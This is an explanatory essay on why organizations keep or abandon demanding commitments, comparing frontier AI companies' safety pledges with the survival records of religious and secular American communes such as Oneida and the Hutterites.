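# Why value commitments endure or dissolve in organizations building powerful AI

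## What it means for an organization to keep a commitment

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly promised to put safety ahead of speed or profit. They have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, and hold back any model they cannot make safe. Some of these promises have lasted, but the companies have weakened or dropped others. AI companies are too young and too few for us to learn why from their records alone, so it helps to look at older organizations whose members also promised to live by demanding principles. In the communes of nineteenth-century America, for example, religious groups tended to outlive secular ones.

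### Commitments, goals and policies

A commitment is a stated promise to act in a certain way even when acting otherwise would be more advantageous. If a company's customers would insist on safety tests anyway, a promise to run them requires no sacrifice, and outsiders learn little from it. The promise starts to matter when a rival is about to release a better model and the tests need another month. Until then, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can tell whether the company will keep it.

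Goals and forecasts are fairly easy to tell apart from commitments. "AI should benefit everyone" is a goal, because it names an outcome and no single act clearly breaks it. A company that says it expects to publish test results with every release has made a forecast, and if it turns out to be wrong, the company has made a mistake but hasn't broken a promise. A policy that the company may revise at will is harder to classify. It can read like a commitment, with thresholds and required responses, and it may bind the staff while it is in force, but the company can release itself by publishing a new version. AI Lab Watch, which tracks what AI companies do about safety, advises them to explain their plans for various situations and to keep those plans distinct from binding commitments.

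Actual documents tend to mix the two. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to a set of voluntary pledges, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not keep the risk below them. This is a full commitment, because it binds the company precisely when it would rather go ahead. But under the preamble, the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they tell the public and give reasons. A company that raised its own threshold and explained why could argue that it had kept its word. Judging such a promise therefore requires knowing who could change its terms, and whether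 they did so before or after it became hard to keep.

### How the Oneida company outlived the Oneida Community

An organization can outlast its commitments. In 1848 the preacher John Humphrey Noyes settled with a few dozen followers near Oneida Creek in central New York. They were Christian Perfectionists, who believed that people could live without sin on earth. They owned everything in common and practised what they called complex marriage, in which every adult man and woman counted as married to every other. They treated exclusive attachment between two people as a fault to correct. The Oneida Community grew from 87 members in 1849 to 306 in 1878 and did well in business, mainly by selling steel animal traps, silk thread and preserved fruit.

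Syracuse University Library's *Oneida Community Mansion House* dates the start of the trouble to around 1874, while the business was still prospering. Noyes was growing old and deaf, and his son Theodore failed in a seven-month trial as leader. The younger generation had weaker religious convictions than the people who had chosen to join, and wanted to form ordinary couples. A professor at a nearby college led the local clergy in a campaign against the community's morals. In June 1879, facing charges, Noyes left for Canada, and in August the members gave up complex marriage. They kept sharing their property until January 1, 1881, when a joint-stock company took over the assets and members received shares according to their years of service. World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Oneida Community Timeline* treats that date as the formal end of the commune. The company later concentrated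 on silverware, and stores still sell cutlery under the Oneida name.

Oneida's commitments to complex marriage and common property plainly did not survive. Oneida Ltd.'s *First Hundred Years, 1848-1948* (1958) takes a more generous view, tracing both the commune and the factory to one belief, that everyone has a right to a measure of security. It offers some evidence. In 1946 the company paid $340,000 in dividends and put $848,000 into employees' bonuses and pensions, on top of wages. By unwritten rule no family was to own more than three per cent of the stock, and executives earned well below the going rate. These were real costs, although the account comes from the company and was written to celebrate it. But the belief has become so general that a pension fund can satisfy it, and the people who gave up their property and their marriages in 1848 had undertaken something much more specific.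 Almost any promise will survive if whoever made it can restate it broadly enough, so the fair test is whether the organization still does what it originally promised.

The members did make one narrow commitment as the community broke up. *Oneida Community: The Breakup* (Robertson, 1972) reprints the agreement that every adult who wanted stock first had to sign. Signers agreed not to sell shares to outsiders for three years unless two-thirds of the directors consented. After that, a seller had to give sixty days' notice and let fellow stockholders buy the shares at their real value, with three arbiters to settle price disputes. This commitment is easier to check than a belief in security because it specifies the act, who can grant an exception, and when the strictest part expires.

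An organization can outlast its commitments, which limits what we can learn from communes about keeping them. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) used records of what 83 American communes demanded of their members to test whether those demands helped the communes survive. Survival is a reasonable measure of the commitment to communal living, because a commune that stops living communally has ended. It is a rough measure of any other commitment, since Oneida gave up complex marriage while it was still a commune. A company, similarly, can withdraw a safety promise and continue operating. A further and perhaps more serious difference is that strict demands on members might well help a commune last, while a promise to hold back a profitable model could shorten the life of the company that keeps it. An AI company's long survival is therefore weak evidence that it kept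 its promise, and in some circumstances might be evidence that it didn't.

### What AI companies have promised

The Seoul pledges define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Frontier AI companies, which build them, have made several kinds of promises. The most detailed are in their safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google has a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies have also made voluntary pledges to governments, including those at Seoul.

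Some companies have gone further and written a purpose into their legal form. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's chapter on the form, *Public Benefit Corporations*, gives directors wide discretion. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision has met the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The people the purpose is meant to benefit have no claim. A PBC's purpose is thus closer to a goal than to a commitment, because directors must weigh it but may still choose profit.

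*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes companies' voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism actually in operation for the most capable AI systems. Legislators have since begun to add legal force, but they have largely built on those commitments. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for instance, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but leave most of the content to the companies, as Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, attributes the strain on these commitments to competition. A company that pauses loses ground to rivals that do not, and the loss grows with the money at stake. It may also lose the investors and computing suppliers it needs to stay at the frontier. On this view, a company can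 break a promise even if its leaders are careful and sincere.

### The free-rider problem

Communes and AI companies both face the free-rider problem, in which members take the benefits of a group without contributing a fair share. According to *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the temptation arises when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, when the burden of contributing outweighs what the member gets back from it, and when one member's choice hardly affects what the rest do. In a commune of a hundred people who divide their harvest equally, someone who works an extra hour bears all of the effort and receives a hundredth of what it produced. Whether there is enough food depends on how hard the others work, and one person's extra hour won't change that. Each member therefore does better by resting, even though they will all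 go hungry if everyone does the same.

The problem can appear within an AI company, where all the staff may want the company to be careful, but each team would prefer that another team's product be delayed for testing. It can also appear between companies. If one company holds back a dangerous model, everyone, including its rivals, is a little safer, but only that company loses the sales.

The comparison with communes is weakest on the last of the encyclopedia's conditions, that one member's choice hardly affects the rest, because there are only a handful of frontier companies and they watch one another closely. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, since each will look for an excuse to leave the work to others. The AI companies are closer in number to the two neighbours, but neighbours can see whether the work is getting done,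 and a company cannot easily see what a rival is training. For such cases, AI Lab Watch suggests a conditional commitment, in which a company promises to take a costly step if it gets assurance that every other frontier company will take it too, and explains what assurance would be enough. With an escape clause, the company instead binds itself now, and the clause releases it under stated conditions, usually a rival's conduct.

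### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation for why some promises last and others don't is that the lasting ones have required sacrifice. David Sloan Wilson's website illustrates the idea with a group that puts newcomers through a painful initiation, which keeps out anyone who doesn't mean to stay. Enduring the initiation is a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because it would not be worthwhile for someone uncommitted. The argument doesn't depend on religion. If it is right, religious communes should outlast secular ones only because they demand more of their members, and an equally demanding secular commune should last as long. For AI companies, the distinctive prediction is that among promises made by the same company, with the same board and staff, those it has already lost revenue or delayed releases to keep should outlast those that have required no sacrifice.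 Even if they do, the sacrifice may not be the reason, because companies may make sacrifices for the promises they cared about most to begin with.

Another explanation is governance structure, which does not require anyone to have sacrificed anything. On this view, promises last when someone with power and no financial stake can enforce them, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive and owns no shares. A promise should then survive a large turnover of staff as long as the enforcer keeps its authority and is willing to use it. It should weaken once the enforcer loses that authority, even if the employees are as devoted as before.

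Selection is change in a group's values caused by who joins, stays and leaves. If selection matters most, promises last where committed people keep joining and staying, and written rules are secondary. We would then expect a promise to fade after the people who cared about it leave, even if the board, charter and policy stay the same. Selection overlaps with costly signals, since a painful initiation is one way to choose members. But a group can also attract committed people through its reputation, without asking them to sacrifice much, and can lose them because a rival pays better.

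A single case will rarely decide between these explanations. At Oneida, the adults who joined had handed over their property, while the children born there had made no such choice. This fits the argument from costly signals, but it fits selection equally well, because birth was replacing recruitment as the source of members. Noyes, who had the authority to hold the community to its practices, left the country two months before it abandoned complex marriage. That timing fits the governance explanation, although Noyes had far too much at stake to count as a disinterested enforcer. Pressure from the clergy alone might have been enough to end the practice.

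Two further conditions change how all three mechanisms work. The first is whether members hold the purpose as a sacred value, one they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. People may accept a hardship as devotion when it serves something sacred and resent the same hardship as an unfair exchange when it does not. Enforcers who regard the mission as sacred will be harder to buy off, as will employees with offers from elsewhere. The second condition is competition, which forces a company to give up more to keep a promise. That makes keeping it a more convincing signal of commitment but also less likely. Rivals can also try to hire away the staff whose convictions the promise depends on. An enforcer may then have to choose, as a commune's elders seldom did, between holding the company to its promise and keeping it competitive enough for the promise to matter.

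## How long religious and secular communes lasted

Most American communes have closed within a few years of opening. In *Counting Communal Longevity*, the historian Tim Miller (2019) searched a database of 3,000 communes, some dating back to the early days of European settlement, and found just over 800 that had been active in at least three different decades. Miller calls this measure rather flawed. It is also generous, since a commune that opened in 1889 and closed in 1900 would count. Many of the 800 are student housing co-operatives or Buddhist monasteries, where residents come and go and the community doesn't depend on the founders' children staying.

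Miller points out that founding dates are much easier to find than closing dates, because many communities drift apart without anyone recording when. A commune that fell apart in its first winter may have left no record at all, so published average lifespans are probably too long. The true gap between religious and secular communes is wider than the records suggest if secular ones vanished this way more often, and narrower if religious ones did.

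### The gap in the nineteenth-century records

Nearly all researchers who have used these records find that religious communes lasted longer than secular ones. Stephan and Stephan (1973), in *Religion and the Survival of Utopian Communities*, studied every utopian community with readily available records that was founded between 1776 and 1900 in what are now the 48 contiguous states. Communities whose members all practised a single faith tended to survive longer. According to the summary in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006), there were 143 communities, and 63% of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. The same paper cites Robert Hine's study of 17 Californian communes, in which the religious ones lasted 20 years on average and the secular ones 10.

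The anthropologist Richard Sosis studied 200 nineteenth-century American communes, 88 religious and 112 secular, in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). In any given year, a secular commune still existing was up to four times as likely to dissolve as a religious one, according to an Economist article excerpted on the blog Overcoming Bias.

That figure compares the chances of closing in a given year. It doesn't mean that religious communes were four times as likely to survive. Suppose that 3% of religious communes and 12% of secular ones close each year. The secular communes are then four times as likely to close, but the share that survives a single year differs much less, at 97% of religious communes and 88% of secular ones. The difference compounds over time, so after twenty-five years at those rates, about 47 of every 100 religious communes would remain, compared with about 4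 of every 100 secular ones.

### Counting what the communes demanded

A gap like this doesn't show why religious communes lasted. They may have lasted because they were religious, because they asked more of their members, or because of something else that tends to go with religion. To separate the first two possibilities, Sosis and Bressler searched the historical sources on their 83 nineteenth-century communes for 22 burdensome requirements. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) lists uniform clothing, abstention from alcohol, limits on communication with outsiders, and surrender of possessions as examples. Sosis and Bressler gave each commune one point for every requirement they found, and recorded a requirement as absent if the sources did not mention it.

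On average, the religious communes lasted 35.6 years and imposed 7.0 requirements, while the secular ones lasted 7.7 years and imposed 3.0. These averages alone don't show whether religion or the number of requirements mattered to how long the communes lasted.

Sosis and Bressler used a regression to estimate how the dissolution rate of communes changed with the number of requirements they placed on members. They included an interaction, which let the effect of a requirement differ between religious and secular communes. If costly signals were the whole explanation, the two effects should have been about the same.

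In religious communes, each additional requirement cut the yearly dissolution rate by roughly 14% (the coefficient was −0.146 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−0.146 is about 0.86). In secular communes the coefficient was +0.077, which would suggest faster dissolution, but it was not statistically significant (p = .286). If requirements made no difference to secular communes, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 29% of the time.

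In the model, a typical religious commune, with 7 requirements for its members, has a yearly dissolution rate of about 3.0%, and a typical secular one, with 3, has a rate of about 9.9%. The coefficient also gives a rate for a religious commune with only 3 requirements.

| Commune | Yearly dissolution rate | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, 7 requirements | 3.0% | 74% | 47% |
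| Religious, 3 requirements | about 5% | about 58% | about 25% |
| Secular, 3 requirements | 9.9% | 35% | 7% |

The last two columns simplify by assuming that the rate stays the same for a commune's whole life. *Paradise Lost?* (2009), an analysis of American communes from 1609 to 1965, found strong evidence that the risk of closing falls as a young organization becomes established (maturation) and rises again as it grows old (senescence). The table also shows better survival for secular communes than Stephan and Stephan's records, in which only 17% reached ten years. Perhaps the communes that left enough documents for someone to score their rules were already more likely to last.

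The secular commune's yearly closure rate is about 3.3 times that of the demanding religious one, and the gap divides into two steps of similar size. A religious commune with the same 3 requirements as the secular one (the middle row) closes at a little over half the secular rate, and four more requirements nearly halve the rate again. The difference in demands therefore accounts for only part of the gap, and only on the religious side. If the secular commune has 7 requirements instead of 3, the model's rate for it rises to around 13%, but the secular coefficient is too uncertain for that figure to be reliable.

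I wouldn't take the model's estimates for communes that demanded nothing literally, since religious communes averaged seven requirements and probably few, if any, had none. The model gives both kinds of commune a rate of about 8% at that point, which would mean that neither religion nor sacrifice helped a commune last without the other.

The secular estimate needs the most careful reading here because AI companies are secular organizations. It is not statistically significant, but the coefficient and its p-value together imply a plausible range from about −0.06 to +0.22, which includes a small benefit. At the favourable end, each requirement would cut a secular commune's yearly rate of dissolution by about 6%. The data are much less compatible with a benefit as large as the one in religious communes. However, secular communes averaged only 3.0 requirements, so few can have been very demanding,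 and there is little evidence about what would have happened to one that asked as much as a strict religious commune. Sosis and Bressler used the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's account of sanctity to explain why the same sacrifice might help a religious commune last but not a secular one.

### Why the result is weaker than it looks

Sosis and Bressler found that the number of requirements a commune placed on its members did not predict dissolution through either internal dispute or economic failure. This contradicts a prediction of the costly-signal argument. If requirements keep out free-riders and help members trust one another, demanding communes should rarely collapse because people quarrel or stop working, even if they remain as exposed as other communes to fires and epidemics.

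This is a serious problem for the theory, because longevity was only a proxy for cooperation. The theory could still be right, since sorting 83 communes by why they dissolved leaves small groups, and the causes are hard to tell apart. People start to quarrel when money runs short, and a former member writing a memoir may blame either one. Still, the data show that demanding religious communes lasted longer, but not that their members cooperated better.

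The scoring is another weak point. Sosis and Bressler counted a requirement as absent if they found no record of it. A commune that ran for fifty years left more letters, rulebooks and visitors' accounts than one that ran for three, so a historian is more likely to find evidence of its ban on coffee. Long-lived communes could therefore look stricter even if all communes had the same rules. But this bias should also have made requirements appear to help secular communes last, which they did not. Missing records are thus unlikely to explain the whole result, although most secular communes may have closed too early for the bias to show.

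Giving every requirement one point also treats a ban on coffee as equal to lifelong celibacy. Celibacy is especially hard to score because it directly affects a commune's survival. *The Success of American Communes* (Thies, 2000) describes the Harmony Society, a German sect that came to America in 1805 under George Rapp, who taught that sex was wrong even between husband and wife. The society reached 1,000 members in 1817, then slowly shrank as they grew old and died. Celibacy may well have bound members together, but it also left them with no children to replace them, and a single point cannot capture both effects.

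Survival could also lead to strictness. A commune that lasts thirty years has thirty years to add rules, and its older members, with nowhere else to go, may accept rules that would have driven them away at the start. Rubin and colleagues recount a related complaint about Rosabeth Moss Kanter's earlier work on communes, which classed a group as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any point. Any tally that covers a commune's whole life has the same problem. To know whether strictness came before survival, a researcher would need the date of each rule, and for most communes nobody recorded the dates.

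Communes were also not assigned at random to be religious or strict. Many of the longest-lived were groups of immigrants who had crossed the Atlantic together, and Rubin and colleagues suggest that they may have lasted partly because religion and language isolated them in a new country. A German-speaking farmer who left such a commune in 1820 had to make a living among strangers in English, and so might have stayed whether or not the commune banned alcohol. A regression can adjust for differences like this only if someone has measured them.

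In a 2013 online discussion, *'Big Gods' book club #3*, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat proposed a simpler alternative, that religious communes may have lasted longer just because they attracted more people. If a religious and a secular commune each lose ten members a year, and the religious one gains twelve while the secular one gains two, the religious one will last longer even if its members cooperate no better. Longevity figures can't rule this out because they don't include how many people joined and left. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan, whose book was being discussed, agreed that the finding had several possible interpretations, and thought the effect was so large that several mechanisms might contribute to it.

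Bourrat also argued that the number of rules might not matter. That is harder to reconcile with the data, since religious communes with more rules lasted longer than those with fewer. Popularity could explain this pattern only if the stricter communes were also more popular. That sounds unlikely but remains possible, since Bader and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which strict religious groups attract more members than lenient ones.

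Thies's own analysis covers more communes over a longer period, 281 that started between 1683 and 1937, and it supports part of this account. Communes were more likely to succeed if they belonged to a pietist sect, one that emphasized personal devotion, and if they scored highly on an index of commitment. But they also did better if they allowed some private property. This fits poorly with the idea that more sacrifice is always better, because giving up property is one of the clearest sacrifices a commune can ask for. Even the Harmony Society, which held its property in common, let members keep household gardens. Bader and colleagues mention a similar result from Hugh Gardner's 1978 study of recently formed communes, in which communal sharing shortened a group's life. Some requirements may demand a lot from members without helping the group, or may even harm it.

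### Communes in the 1990s

Bader and colleagues thought that most earlier researchers had found a gap in how long religious and secular communes lasted but had not checked whether something else explained it. One of the few earlier regressions, by Benjamin Zablocki, had only 37 cases. Bader and colleagues wanted a larger sample and found one in the directories of the Fellowship for Intentional Community, which lists communal groups of all kinds, from urban vegetarians who share a loft to Christian farmers.

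The researchers tried to find out which of 550 communes listed in 1995 still existed in 2000. They determined the status of 399 from directories, newsletters, telephone listings and internet searches. They wrote to the last known addresses of the other 151 and received 55 replies, which brought the sample to 454. Of these, 85 had disbanded. One in California closed when the land under it was sold. A New Age farm in Colorado blamed, among other things, "too much transient energy". The researchers left the remaining 96 communes out of the study, though many of them had probably closed as well.

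Religious communes again survived at a higher rate, though the gap was smaller, with 86% lasting the five years against 78% of the others. Religion no longer had a statistically significant effect in a regression that controlled for size, age, land ownership, leadership, location, income sharing, joining fees and shared meals. Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive. Bader and colleagues concluded that religion had no simple, direct effect on survival and that earlier research had "almost invariably reached the wrong conclusion".

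Their results don't support so strong a conclusion. After adjustment, the coefficient for religion was 0.395, not zero, which means religion still multiplied the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of closing) by 1.48. Before adjustment, the odds were about 6.1 for religious communes and 3.5 for the others, a ratio of about 1.77. For a secular commune with a 78% chance of surviving, multiplying the odds by 1.48 would raise that chance to about 84%. On the regression's logarithmic scale, more than two-thirds of the original association remained.

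The effect of religion lost significance partly because the sample had shrunk. Many communes had not answered every question, so the regression covered only 233 of the 454. Bader and colleagues report no standard errors, but a rough calculation from their percentages suggests that in a sample of 233 with the same mix of communes, even the unadjusted gap would not have been significant, with a p-value of around 0.1. By the same calculation, the adjusted result is compatible with religion lowering the odds of survival by a quarter and with religion tripling them, so the regression is weak evidence either way.

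The regression left out communes that did not report who owned their land, and these failed at about three times the rate of the rest, although Bader and colleagues describe the missing cases as essentially random across the variables in their analysis. Of the 382 communes that reported ownership, about 86% survived. Subtracting these from the full sample leaves 72 that did not report it, of which only about 57% survived. The published figures are not enough to tell whether leaving them out made religion look weaker or stronger.

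Controlling for age raises a subtler problem, because the religious communes may have been older as a result of being religious. On average, they had started about 3.5 years earlier than the secular ones in the sample, and each additional year of age raised the odds of survival by about 8%. Bader and colleagues treat this as an indirect benefit, with religious communes doing better partly because they were older. But a commune from 1975 could appear in the 1995 directory only if it had already survived for twenty years, and if religion helps communes survive, more of the religious ones would have made it that far.

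The few secular communes that lasted twenty years were presumably unusually resilient. Comparing them with religious communes of the same age hides some of religion's advantage, because the religious communes that lasted that long were more ordinary. Controlling for age is still reasonable, since the risk of closing changes as communes get older, but the adjusted figure could understate religion's effect over a commune's whole life. Religious communes also had their survival advantage despite a handicap in land ownership. Only 37% of them owned their land, compared with nearly 58% of the others.

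The article's figure for the effect of size is also wrong. A commune's odds of survival rose by 60% with each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of membership, which means having about 2.7 times as many members, not with each 1% increase in membership, as the article states. Doubling membership raises the odds by about 39%, and adding 1% raises them by about half a percent. The effect is still substantial, and it matters for Bourrat's suggestion. If religious communes survived because they recruited more people, they would also have been larger, so controlling for size would hide part of the reason they lasted.

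Land ownership had the largest of the three effects that the article expresses as a percentage. It reports that communes that owned their land were 154% more likely to survive, but this again refers to odds. The survival rate was 90% for communes that owned their land and 82% for those that did not. Bader and colleagues suggest that owners can't be evicted by a landlord who loses interest, or that owning land may simply be a sign that a commune has money. Neither explanation involves devotion, and either could apply to a secular commune as much as a religious one.

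Bader and colleagues did not directly test Sosis and Bressler's main finding, that requirements helped religious communes last longer but not secular ones. They included joining fees, income sharing and rural location as rough measures of how much a commune asked of its members, and none of the three had a significant effect. But they estimated each effect for all communes together, without an interaction between religion and requirements, so they could easily have missed an effect that existed only in religious communes. A joining fee is also a fairly mild demand compared with celibacy or giving up everything one owns.

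Strict demands have become rare in the communities listed in these directories. Rubin and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 of them and got 215 usable responses, usually from one person per community. At most a handful required members to sign over all their property or give up alcohol. Neither a shared religion nor the number of membership requirements predicted how satisfied communities were with how they made decisions. Satisfaction was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale in communities that had no leader and gave members an equal say.

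That result is weak evidence about survival, since communities that had already folded could not answer. The outcome was also satisfaction with decision-making, so it is not very surprising that the structure of decision-making predicted it best. A better modern test would need communes that still ask a great deal of their members, and some exist. Miller puts the Hutterites, a Christian movement whose members hold their goods in common, at about 50,000 people in some 500 North American colonies. The directory that Bader and colleagues used did not cover traditional monasteries or Hutterite colonies, except for one Hutterite entry from Spokane, which they removed because it listed 40,000 members.

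## How sacrifice screens and binds members

Hutterites go to church every day, pray before and after communal meals, and live without radios, jewellery, musical instruments or tobacco. In return, their colonies provide for them and support unusually large families. Sosis (2003) asks in *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* why more outsiders don't put up with the rules to get the benefits.

People can perform a ritual without believing in it. The anthropologist William Irons, who lived among the Yomut Turkmen of northern Iran, thought that if he had stayed for good, the best way to be accepted would have been to convert to Islam and practise it conspicuously. If an unbeliever can do that, a demanding rule won't necessarily keep free-riders out. Where strict groups last, their rules may help in some other way, by making life outside less attractive, by convincing people who watch, or by giving members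 something to lose.

### Screening out free-riders

Suppose that membership is worth 10 points more than life outside, and that each requirement costs a believer 1 point and a free-rider 3. With three requirements, a free-rider pays 9 points for something worth 10, and joins. With four, the price rises to 12 and the free-rider stays away, while a believer pays only 4. Believers still come out ahead with nine requirements, break even at ten, and leave if there are more. Anything from four to nine requirements therefore separates the two. Sosis derives the same condition in general form:

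cost to a believer < extra value of membership < cost to a free-rider

Requirements screen out free-riders only if they burden free-riders more than believers. If each requirement took 2 points of benefit from everyone, both types would join a group with four requirements and avoid one with six, and no number of requirements would separate them. Believers are best off in a group with just enough requirements to keep free-riders away, because they keep 6 points of benefit with four requirements but only 1 point with nine.

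Brusse (2019), in *Modelling Religious Signalling*, warns that social scientists have used the term "costly signalling" in confusing ways. Some signals are honest because nobody can fake them, and others because sending them burdens fakers more, or benefits them less, than sincere people. Even a large sacrifice may not convince others. People who become ultra-Orthodox Jews as adults give up far more than those born into the community, who never ate forbidden foods such as shrimp in the first place. Yet Sosis notes that established families are often reluctant to let their children marry these newcomers.

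Sosis suggests that a rule is harder on free-riders because people judge differently what they are missing, even though a day's fast lasts equally long for everyone. A believer who expects damnation for breaking the fast hardly counts the missed meals as a loss, while a sceptic finds each hour harder. Performing a ritual can also change what people believe. In some experiments, an act as small as signing a petition shifted people's attitudes. A recruit who starts out unsure and takes part every week may come to believe, while a firm sceptic grows tired of it and leaves. If so, the burdens in the example can change, and each requirement might take 2 points from a recruit at first but only 1 later.

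Demanding groups should then lose many newcomers and few veterans, and some do. By one estimate that Sosis cites, up to 90% of new members leave cults within the first several years. Among the Shakers, a celibate sect, newcomers were about twice as likely to leave as established members. Hutterite colonies lose only about 2% of their members, but this is weak evidence of screening because nearly all Hutterites were born in a colony. Their formal English schooling also ends at eighth grade, which leaves them unqualified for most jobs outside, so some may stay because they have nowhere to go rather than because they believe.

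Private rituals are harder to explain, because nobody can check whether a member prays alone. Free-riders skip them, so in the example believers lose 1 point for each private ritual and free-riders lose nothing. In a group with three public requirements and four private ones, believers would lose 7 points and free-riders 9, and the free-riders would still join. Sosis argues that private rituals help because people who perform them convince themselves they are committed. That may well be true, but the benefit then comes from strengthening belief. Directly, private rituals use up sacrifices that believers could have made in public, where they would have deterred free-riders.

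Sosis also suggests that religious groups become stricter when the outside world grows more tempting, and that this partly explains modern fundamentalism. The screening condition alone doesn't predict this. If better opportunities outside cut the extra value of membership from 10 points to 6, three requirements are enough to deter free-riders, and believers leave if there are more than six. A group in that position should relax its rules, unless the rules also make the outside world less attractive.

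### Making outside activities costlier

*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) offers such an explanation without assuming any special religious motive. It treats religion as a club good, which members produce and enjoy together and which improves as each of them participates more fully. Hymns sound better in a full church where everyone sings, but each person is tempted to let the others do the singing. A rule that makes outside activities less enjoyable can correct this. Someone who wears conspicuous clothes and can't drink gets less out of an evening elsewhere, and so spends more evenings with the congregation. Rational people might accept a strange prohibition because it also binds everyone else, which gives them all a livelier church.

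*Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea with students at George Mason University. Each student received 10 tokens to divide between a private account and an account shared with three others. A token in the shared account paid 0.40 to each of the four, or 1.60 in all. In the ordinary game, a token in the private account paid its owner 1.00. Each student therefore earned the most by keeping every token, although all four would have earned more if everyone shared everything than if everyone kept everything.

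In the sacrifice version, students chose a lower return on their private accounts, from 0.95 down to 0.55 per token. The researchers grouped students who made similar choices and gave each group the average return its members had chosen. Nobody received the money lost this way.

This kind of sacrifice hurts free-riders most, even if nobody believes in anything. When the private return falls from 0.95 to 0.60, a student who keeps all 10 tokens loses 3.50, while a student who keeps only three loses 1.05. The ratio is close to the three-to-one difference in the earlier example, and it arises only because free-riders keep more in the account that the sacrifice devalues.

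The students sorted themselves much as the theory predicts. In the sessions that began with an ordinary game, 12 students played as free-riders, and none of them later chose a group with a sacrifice. Of the 25 conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, 14 chose one. But these choices don't show whether students gave more in these groups because of who had joined or because keeping tokens paid less. To find out, Aimone and colleagues assigned another 40 students to groups at random. The table shows the average number of tokens that students put into the shared account.

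| Round with sacrifice | How groups formed | High-sacrifice groups | Lowest-sacrifice groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | By choice | 7.00 | 1.92 |
| First | At random | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Second | By choice | 7.25 | 1.40 |
| Second | At random | 4.38 | 1.83 |

In the first round, the gap vanished when students could not choose their group, so sorting seems to account for all of it. In the second round, a gap of 2.55 tokens remained, a little under half of the 5.85 among students who chose. That suggests the lower private return also pushed people to share, but the size of the remaining gap is very uncertain because each average for randomly assigned students comes from only 12 or 16 people. Besides bringing generous people together, sorting may also encourage conditional cooperators to give, because they have good reason to expect generosity from three partners who all chose to make a sacrifice.

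By a rough calculation from these averages, students who chose high-sacrifice groups earned about 13 in the first round, compared with about 11 in the lowest-sacrifice groups, even after giving up much of their private return. The students were anonymous strangers with no shared doctrine, so sacrifice can help a secular group cooperate, at least briefly. But they played only three rounds, while members of a secular commune had to keep making sacrifices for years.

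### Convincing people who watch

A sacrifice can also influence people who don't make it. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, Henrich starts from the fact that people learn much of what they know from others, which makes them easy to deceive. A respected person can profit by recommending something they don't believe in. Learners can protect themselves by looking for acts that would be too harmful for someone to perform if they didn't hold the stated belief. For example, a neighbour who says a mushroom is safe and then eats it would be risking poisoning if they were lying.

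Henrich later called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They could explain why martyrs win converts and why religious leaders take vows of poverty or chastity. They might also explain why millions of people know about Mickey Mouse but nobody worships him, since children never see adults give up anything for his sake. In Henrich's mathematical model, a practice that involves sacrifice and the belief behind it can sustain each other even if the belief is false. People perform the practice because they believe, and others come to believe because they see it performed.

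A later simulation applied similar learning rules to 300 artificial agents who could join or leave groups that demanded different amounts of sacrifice. In 94 of 100 runs, each lasting 5,000 steps, the surviving groups demanded more on average than those that had died out, and the difference was statistically significant in 60. Whether leaders' behaviour matched their stated beliefs mattered more. Surviving groups had more consistent leaders in every run, significantly so in 87, while leaders' charisma made a significant difference in only 8. Adding hostile outsiders increased the number of agents in high-sacrifice groups by about 48%.

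These results illustrate the theory but don't test it against real groups. The designers built in the assumption that costly displays reduce suspicion. Their formulas also give less weight to each encounter with a costly group, whether good or bad. An agent in such a group therefore reacts less to a hypocritical fellow member, which may explain some of the stability.

### Holding people who have already joined

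Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, distinguishes commitment to staying in a group, to its other members, and to its norms. Sacrifice and investment both encourage people to stay. Giving up alcohol is a sacrifice, while handing over a farm is an investment that the member can benefit from only by remaining.

Whether a sacrifice keeps doubters in or drives them out depends on when they make it. Imagine a farmer who gives a commune land worth 8 points in return for a membership worth 10. The farmer later loses faith and now values membership at only 2. If the commune would return the land, leaving would be worth 8, and the farmer would go. If it wouldn't, the farmer does better to stay. A daily requirement drives doubters out, because they must keep meeting it and may soon decide membership isn't worth the trouble. A commune that wants only sincere members should therefore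 prefer daily demands to a large contribution on joining, provided new recruits can afford to leave.

Past sacrifices can also change how people feel about their group, even though a sacrifice that can't be recovered shouldn't affect a strictly rational person's next decision. Sosis cites experiments from 1959 and 1966 in which people who had gone through a harsher initiation valued their group more highly afterwards.

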